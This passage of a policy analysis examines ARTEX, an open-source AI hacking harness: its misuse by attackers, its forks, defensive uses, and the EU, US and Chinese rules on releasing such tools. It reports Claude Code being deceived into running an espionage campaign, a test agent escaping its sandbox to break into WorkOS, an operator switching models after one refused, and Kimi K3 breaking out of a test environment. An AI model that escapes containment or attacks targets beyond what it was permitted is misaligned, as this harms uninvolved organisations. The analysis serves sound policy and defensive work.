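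HexStrike AI is much closer to ARTEX and came out about a year earlier. It connects AI models to more than 150 security tools. Within hours of its release, attackers on underground forums were discussing how to use it on newly disclosed flaws, according to Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025). The forum posts were boasts, but Google's investigators have since found HexStrike AI in real break-ins. They have also found three similar open-source frameworks, CAIRN, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI. Chinese-speaking attackers used CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, and took control of administrator accounts three to four days after installing the agent.

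Attackers don't even need a framework made for hacking:

- The Chinese group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 had persuaded the model that it was doing defensive tests. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*.
- In January and February 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI tools in an attack on 600 firewalls in 55 countries, Check Point Research reports.
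- In the spring, an attacker with an AI coding chatbot and a file of instructions planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) adds that Google found OpenClaw's folders on a different attacker's server, which later managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

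Hermes Agent can also run commands directly on its owner's machine and keep notes between sessions, which covers a good part of what a hacking harness has to do. ARTEX adds a planner and a set of tools suited to break-ins, and a page for monitoring the agents. A capable programmer could build something similar, and some attackers have. The most independent operation that Google had found by mid-November used a home-made framework, exploit_agent. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026), exploit_agent compared web applications before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and wrote and launched an exploit, all without human involvement.

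So the claim that attackers had no substitute is false as it stands. On 14 July, twelve days before ARTEX appeared, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) described AI doing the hands-on work in live break-ins, including a criminal attack on several Mexican government agencies.

But so many different groups switched to ARTEX within three months that the substitutes were probably not as good. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks run by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. HexStrike AI had been available for a year without anything comparable happening. Cheap models also improved over the same period, and news coverage in October drew criminals' attention to ARTEX, which may be part of the explanation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 70 of the ARTEX servers found by Censys were also running CyberStrikeAI, so many operators evidently use ARTEX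 alongside other tools.

The marginal risk is therefore probably well above zero but well below the total harm in the table. ARTEX seems to have made these attacks possible perhaps some months earlier than similar tools would have. Defenders could have used those months to fix flaws.

### Copies that stayed in use

Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX one day after CrowdStrike's report, but this quick withdrawal had little visible effect. Vapor Panda started using the tool nine days later. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, the security company Infrawatch saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November and counted more than 130 variants. Some are translations, and some have new names, such as ScopeWeaver.

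ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, said in October that ARTEX had begun as a personal project of one of its product managers, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*. In November the company claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a commercial edition, ARTEX Pro. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

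When a tool is withdrawn, attackers lose the author's updates and have to judge for themselves which copy to trust. Downloading a stranger's version may well get them hacked. But several groups maintain forks, so withdrawal is an inconvenience at most.

A harness can become more useful with age, unlike most software, because its operator can connect each new model as it comes out. The ARTEX code of 8 October will produce better attack plans next year if the models available then are better planners, even if nobody edits the code. An attack harness can therefore stay useful to attackers for longer than an exploit, which stops working once people have installed the fix.

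The premise that nobody can undo a release is therefore true, as ARTEX clearly shows. That doesn't make publication wrong, since useful programs are just as permanent, but authors have to think about misuse before they publish. Anyone who looked at HexStrike AI's first day in 2025 could have predicted what would happen to ARTEX.

### What defenders got out of it

The best-known defensive use of ARTEX involved an accidental attack on WorkOS, a company that provides software for developers. On 30 October, WorkOS discovered that somebody had been copying data from an internal sales tool, including business contacts and summaries of conversations with customers. A security researcher came forward who had been testing ARTEX in a supposedly isolated environment. The agent had escaped and attacked WorkOS, which had nothing to do with the test.

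menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* reports that an independent firm matched the researcher's records with WorkOS's own logs, which supports this account. Nobody has published how the agent escaped. The researcher told WorkOS that they had deleted the data and had not shared it, and the company has no way to verify this completely.

WorkOS had made the break-in easy. The sales tool was open to the internet, accepted a predictable password meant for development, and did not limit how much data a visitor could take. The break-in went undiscovered for five days. The company has since cut its internal tools off from the internet, changed the passwords and keys, and begun using ARTEX to test its own systems.

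Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports a warning from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, that ARTEX's limits on what the agents may attack are rules and instructions that the software doesn't technically enforce. Whether an agent stays within them depends on the model and the settings, which makes the researcher's accident less surprising. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent had the same weakness when it deleted her email, but it harmed the person who had installed it.

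Harmful uses of ARTEX are more likely to become public than beneficial ones, and any comparison of the two has to allow for that. Victims of break-ins often have to announce them, and security companies gain publicity by describing attacks. A company that runs ARTEX on its own website, finds a weak password and changes it has nothing to announce. Counting installations doesn't help much either. Censys found 1,465 servers with an ARTEX control page open to the internet, and about 155 of them also ran something else it classifies as a threat, such as software for controlling hacked machines. The other 90% or so could belong to testers, curious people, or criminals who keep their other tools on separate servers.

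Defenders also had alternatives to ARTEX, such as using the tools its agents run, hiring testers, or using HexStrike AI. Anyone who discounts the attacks because criminals had alternatives must discount the defensive benefit for the same reason.

Even so, the known harm is much larger than the known benefit. The harm includes millions of stolen records and espionage against governments, while the documented benefit is that one company decided to test itself after a break-in. Unreported tests would have to be both common and very effective to match that harm. They may become so, since ARTEX is cheap and anybody can now check what its agents would find. In the first four months, though, attackers almost certainly gained more from it than defenders did.

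### Who could have stopped an attack

Autumn-27 could have made the software refuse any target outside a fixed list. Attackers would have deleted the check, as anyone with a copy of an open harness can, but the WorkOS researcher presumably would not have. Safeguards in an open attack tool can still prevent accidents, which would have been useful here.

The companies that provide the models can stop an attack at once by refusing, because ARTEX can't do anything without a model. Of the ten installations examined, three had American models set up. The only model Check Point saw refuse was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the operator switched to more permissive Chinese models. The attacker of the South Korean banks had used Claude Code, so closed models didn't always refuse either.

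Most operators used DeepSeek's cheaper models. The FBI noted their low price and found no visible safeguards when the operator described the work as penetration testing. Providers struggle to tell an authorised test from a crime because the requests can be identical, and only the operator knows whether the target's owner has agreed. DeepSeek could close the accounts of customers who attack ministries, but its weights are public, so those customers could rent the same model elsewhere or run it themselves, as Vapor Panda may have done. The same is true of GLM-5.3 and other open-weight models.

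Account bans also work badly because attackers often use other people's accounts. Amazon's decoy systems recorded what were probably ARTEX agents searching for access keys to commercial AI models, and the attackers used the stolen keys to pay for more searches. Google reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day from such thefts. Underground shops resell the access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

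Model providers can still hinder attackers. Google disabled the accounts and other resources of a Chinese espionage group that was using Gemini to design an attack framework, before the group got beyond trying to build it. Google's investigators also consider the cost of the best models one of the main obstacles for attackers, which is presumably why attackers steal access to them.

Hosting companies may have been in the best position to act. Check Point counted 1,608 live, publicly reachable ARTEX servers, of which 882 (54%) were in the United States and 103 in China. When a server's public page identifies it as an attack console, the hosting company can ask its customer for proof of permission. Attackers could hide the page, and many surely would.

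The victims had more control than anyone else over whether the attacks succeeded, because most of the attacks relied on leaked passwords, keys that nobody had cancelled and old systems that nobody was monitoring. Cancelling a leaked key stops ARTEX, its 130 variants and human attackers from using it. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, found that about 64% of the working secrets it had discovered on GitHub in 2022 still worked four years later.

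### Why ordinary agents are a different case

An attack tool such as ARTEX works the same way for criminals as for its intended users. It finds a weak password and logs in whether or not the owner agreed to a test. A criminal who uses OpenClaw or Hermes Agent, by contrast, has to turn it to a purpose that hardly any of its users share.

The four premises therefore apply differently to a general-purpose harness. It adds less to an attacker's abilities, since the attacker still has to supply the hacking tools and a plan. The substitutes are better and include closed products such as Claude Code. Its release is just as permanent. But its benefits also extend to everyone who uses it to answer email or write software. If the makers of Hermes Agent had kept its code private, they would have prevented few attacks, perhaps none, and deprived many people of a useful tool.

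The line between the two kinds of software is blurry, however. HexStrike AI largely connects existing models to existing security tools, and somebody could write a skill that does something similar for an ordinary assistant. That skill would raise nearly the same questions as ARTEX, even though the harness underneath it would not. It makes more sense to judge a package by what its author assembled it to do than by whether it contains an agent. By that test, ARTEX needed far more caution than it got, starting with limits that the software enforced and some way of knowing who the first users were.

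## Rules and intermediate forms of release

ARTEX's author could decide alone how cautious to be, because few rules address the publication of such tools. How European law applies depends mainly on whether the publisher does business with the software. American federal law imposes almost no requirements on publishers, and China has drafted export controls based on what the software can do.

The rules affect publishers differently. A hobbyist might put the harness of an email agent on GitHub and earn nothing from it. A company might sell an agent, or give the harness away and charge for services, as Nous Research does. Another publisher might release a security testing framework for free or sell it, as ThreatBook does with ARTEX Pro.

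### The AI Act's exemption for open source

The EU's AI Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Article 2 exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they fall under the Act's bans, count as high-risk, or have transparency duties under Article 50.

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended use is, for example, screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. A company that publishes an open-source agent for sorting job applications will therefore have to meet the same requirements as a closed competitor from 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment in July postponed these duties because the technical standards were late.

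The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The provider of an AI system that deals directly with people must make sure they know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The provider must also mark generated content so that software can detect it, though providers of older systems had until 2 December to do this. Both duties apply even to systems released under an MIT licence.

It is less clear who has these duties when a harness is released without a model. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce its output. In an agent, the model does this, so OpenClaw's code on GitHub may be only a component. Whoever connects it to a model and offers the result under their own name is probably the provider. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) takes this view of companies that put their brand on a chatbot. If a plumbing firm uses an OpenClaw agent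 to answer customers under the firm's name, it must tell them they are dealing with an AI, and it will probably need its model supplier's help with the marking.

The hobbyist almost certainly has no duties as a provider, because those duties apply only to someone who supplies a system in the course of a commercial activity. According to one of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, the open-source exemptions aren't meant for components that the publisher makes money from, for example through paid support. On that reading, Nous Research's subscriptions could disqualify Hermes Agent from the exemption.

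People who run an agent for purely private purposes have no duties under the Act. A business that runs one must help its staff understand AI and must disclose deepfakes. If it uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, it may take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system, even though the publisher never intended that use. Data-protection law applies separately.

Under the Act's separate rules for models, a developer who publishes weights under a free licence, along with information about the model's design, doesn't have to write the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and customers, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future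 of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the largest Chinese models took about twice that. Developers who offer these models in the EU must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if the licence is open. The European Commission has been able to fine model developers since August.

These rules mostly don't apply to people who remove a model's safeguards. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

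### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products that contain software, will probably affect open agents more than the AI Act does. It places no duties on people who publish free software outside any commercial activity or who only contribute code to someone else's project. Publishers can accept donations that only cover costs without losing this exemption.

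Manufacturers have the full set of duties. A company can be a manufacturer even if its software is free, for instance if it uses the software to sell other services. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send details within 72 hours. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From 11 December 2027, they must ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

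The reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using. The researchers who found the weakness in Claude's Dispatch feature knew of no attacks that used it, so Anthropic probably had nothing to report. From 2027, manufacturers must fix flaws without delay, and leaving one open for almost six months would be hard to defend.

The Act sets lighter rules for open-source stewards, organisations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer. The OpenClaw Foundation seems to fit this description. A steward must write down and follow a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. Regulators can't fine a steward. These duties appear to begin in December 2027, because the article that sets them out isn't among those that took effect early.

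Nobody could therefore fine the foundation for leaving OpenClaw's sandbox off by default. But a company that sells a product built on OpenClaw counts as a manufacturer and will have to ship it with secure settings. It must also check the open-source components it uses, report any flaws to the maintainers and, where appropriate, share its fix. If companies comply, businesses that can pay for repairs will take over some of the work volunteers now do.

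The Act protects a product's users but not the people they attack with it. If ThreatBook sells ARTEX Pro in the EU, ThreatBook must make the product hard for criminals to break into, but it doesn't have to ask whom its customers are attacking. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish people who distribute hacking tools, but only if they intend others to commit crimes with them. That intent would be difficult to prove in the case of Autumn-27, who condemned the misuse and withdrew the code.

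### The United States

No federal statute specifically covers publishing an AI agent. Ordinary law still prohibits a company from deceiving customers about what its agent does with their data, and makes it a crime to use a testing framework to break into computers without permission. California, New York and Illinois have safety laws for the developers of the largest models, but these don't apply to people who publish a harness.

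The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would change little for publishers of models, because it imposes no conditions on releasing one. According to Rep. Gabe Evans' office (*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026), the bill would have the Department of Commerce look for barriers to the use of American open models and help companies adopt them. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for risks such as censorship, weak safeguards and threats to Americans' data, and publish comparisons with American models. Because the bill is about models, a harness like OpenClaw would benefit only indirectly.

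The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. It will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the next Congress.

A stricter bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies that train the most powerful models to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside review. Companies that only use other developers' tools would have the lightest duties. The bill's backer Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, hoped in September for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By early December attention had moved to chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add stricter export controls on them to the year-end defence bill.

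The White House has chosen not to test open-weight models before release. In June President Trump signed an order for a voluntary programme that gives the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August officials told the leading American companies, in a closed meeting, that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* relies on unnamed participants for this, and the government has not published the framework. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, cites American press accounts that American open-weight models are also exempt. The programme covers only closed American models with top hacking abilities, though officials could add open models later if their abilities improve sharply.

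It seems odd to exempt open-weight models from testing before release, since nobody can recall them afterwards. The exemption is practical for Chinese models, because the US government could hardly expect DeepSeek to hand over an unreleased model voluntarily, and it can download the weights as soon as they are public. CAISI has assessed Z.ai's models without a pre-release programme, although a test after release can't delay the release. This reason doesn't apply to American open-weight models, whose developers are within the government's reach. Testing these models before release would also be more useful than testing a hosted model, which its maker can still repair or switch off.

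Some officials have considered going further and restricting open-weight models. Others, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, want to support American ones and say that regulation would be out of date within 48 hours.

### China's draft export ban

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them AI-related, to the country's export-control list. They would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg report that the ban would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson was particularly concerned about technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code on its own. A separate ban would cover agents that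 serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*.

The licence requirement would cover the weights of large models. By ChinaTalk's reading, a model needs a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds the condition that the model was trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Without that condition, almost every leading Chinese model would need a licence.

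Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. That would protect people who have downloaded Kimi K3, but not necessarily the next release, which isn't public yet. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source work, so a developer would only have to register. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to rush large models out before the rules become final. Exporters must already register under interim rules, and the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

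Existing copies of ARTEX would presumably be exempt too, since they are public. A new version, or ARTEX Pro sold to a foreign customer, might fall under the ban. But ARTEX depends on the model connected to it, so officials could apply the ban to the model, the harness or the two together. The proposal was still a draft in November.

| | Hobbyist's harness | Company's agent | Security-testing framework |
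|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Almost certainly nothing | Transparency duties; high-risk duties from December 2027 for uses such as hiring | Nothing if non-commercial; otherwise like any other agent |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Nothing | Reports of exploited flaws now; full security duties from December 2027 | Nothing if non-commercial; otherwise like any other product |
| US federal law | No specific duty | Ordinary consumer law; voluntary tests for makers of the strongest closed models | No duty to check users |
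| China's draft | Probably nothing | Possibly a licence, if it includes a large Chinese model | Possibly a ban on export, unless the code is already public |

None of the Western rules in the table would have required ARTEX's author to find out who was downloading it. China's draft is the only rule aimed at what an attack tool can do, but it applies to exports, so it would not protect targets inside China.

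### What Chinese developers hold back

Several Chinese companies have begun to limit what they publish. On 3 December DeepSeek released a policy that sets conditions for publishing weights. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company reasons that the safeguards on its own servers don't apply to published weights. DeepSeek therefore assesses the release of weights separately from its web and API services. Without those safeguards in place, it tests each model it plans to publish for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

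The policy compares each new model with existing ones in every risk area, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026):

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish them after an ordinary safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. They need extra analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from a new ethics committee. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* adds that DeepSeek must also consider releasing them in stages.
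- L3 models match or beat the best closed models. DeepSeek will publish them only if its assessment finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines, and it must keep a written record of the decision.

This is a marginal-risk test, since an L1 model gives attackers little they couldn't already download. By this test, GLM-5.3 would probably have been L2 for cyberattacks at release, because it was the strongest open-weight model at hacking but some months behind the closed ones.

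One weakness is that the baseline moves. A model that is L2 in December becomes L1 as soon as a less careful competitor publishes something stronger, although the model is no less dangerous. If every developer used this rule, the least cautious one would set the baseline for all of them. Another weakness is that the committee consists mainly of DeepSeek staff, with outside experts only when necessary. Liu doubts that such promises will hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

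Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. Ding and Anderson connect this with the government's proposals but don't quote a reason from Alibaba. The company may also have had a commercial reason, since keeping the weights private lets it charge everyone who uses the model.

Tencent and Moonshot instead published models with reduced hacking abilities, Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Moonshot also had a warning from its earlier Kimi K3, which broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to attack other companies.

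Leaving hacking material out of the training is probably more durable than training a model to refuse. Someone who removes the refusals from GLM-5.3 recovers abilities the model already had, whereas someone who wants Hy4 to be good at hacking has to teach it, which takes data and skill. Leaving the material out does not remove all the risk, and Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that no method can. A model that is good at programming already knows much of what an attacker needs. How much the omission hinders defenders is also uncertain. Ding and Anderson write that the recent Chinese models are better at defence, but finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it.

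The loss of general ability seems small, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on Raschka's index in early December.

### The July letter and the company that did not sign

American companies have mostly argued against limits. The open letter of 24 July, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), now has more than 200 signatories. They include companies that keep their strongest models closed, such as OpenAI and Google, as well as Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. OpenClaw, Nous Research, Ollama, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike are also on the list, but Anthropic isn't.

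Besides the economic case, the signatories make a safety argument. They write that closed models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They argue that open weights let more people find weaknesses and build defences. They concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they say the right response "is not to prohibit open weights".

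That is an argument against a ban, but a developer can also delay a release, publish a weaker version or let defenders try the model first. The signatories support testing, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard is sensible for a hosted model, which its maker can fix once somebody has demonstrated the harm, but it suits released weights badly because by then thousands of people have copies.

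The letter also asks politicians not to confuse distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, with theft. OpenAI and Google signed it, although a loose rule on distillation benefits smaller developers and the owners of the strongest closed models have more to lose.

Anthropic's position is closer to DeepSeek's new policy than to the letter. Guillaume Princen, its head of international business, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation replied that both kinds have vulnerabilities and that people can fix the ones they can see. Gilbert's reply applies better to a harness, where a programmer can correct the faulty line, than to weights, because a better version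 of a model doesn't replace the old copies.

### Forms of release between open and closed

In the table, "full open source" means that the harness, the weights and the training data all have open licences. The forms of release in the other rows lose some of the benefits, usually in exchange for money or control.

| Form of release | Inspection | Modification | Local running | Data control | Reproducibility | Can the maker withdraw it? |
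|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full open source | Yes, though weights reveal little | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, if run locally | Best available | No |
| Source-available | Yes | Within the licence | Usually | Yes, if run locally | Yes, for a saved copy | Not existing copies |
| Open harness, rented model | Harness only | Harness only | Harness only | Files yes, prompts no | Harness only | The model, yes |
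| Delayed release | Later | Later | Later | Later | Later | Only before the release date |
| Vetted access | Approved users can test it | Rarely | Usually not | By contract | While access lasts | Yes |
| Audit without publication | Auditors only | No | Depends on the product | Depends on the product | Auditors only | The product, yes |

The restrictions in source-available licences mostly hurt competitors, which indirectly hurts users who would need a competitor to take over an abandoned agent. In some of these licences, the restrictions expire. Under the Business Source License, which HashiCorp chose for Terraform, each version becomes open source after at most four years.

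Delayed release gives up nothing permanently, but its value depends on what happens during the delay. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which is very little time given how slowly maintainers fix flaws. Several months would be more useful, but a competitor may publish an equally strong model in that time, and the delay would then protect nobody.

Companies also have little reason to end a delay once they have started it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade to address this. American laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the theft of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a fixed schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The paper acknowledges that the range of models strong enough to compete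 with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish is narrow. Because a fixed schedule creates pressure to pass models, the proposal depends on evaluators being able to reject them.

Anthropic chose vetted access for Mythos Preview. This form of release is the easiest to withdraw, which makes it unreliable for users. The government's order in June, for example, cut off customers of Mythos 5. Approved users normally can't change the model themselves. Their data goes to the provider under the terms they agreed to, although an attested private cloud could reduce what the provider sees.

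Vetted access makes more sense for an attack framework than for a general assistant. If Autumn-27 had run ARTEX as a service for security testers who could prove they had their clients' permission, the operators of the cryptocurrency campaign would probably not have gained access, and Autumn-27 could have closed any account that attacked a bank. But testers would have had to send details of their clients' weaknesses through someone else's server, and skilled attackers could still have used CyberStrikeAI.

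If a company has its agent audited without publishing the code, the result applies only to the version the auditors examined, and readers have to trust that the company showed the auditors everything relevant. But auditors can check things that no open licence covers, such as how long a model company actually keeps the emails an agent sends it.
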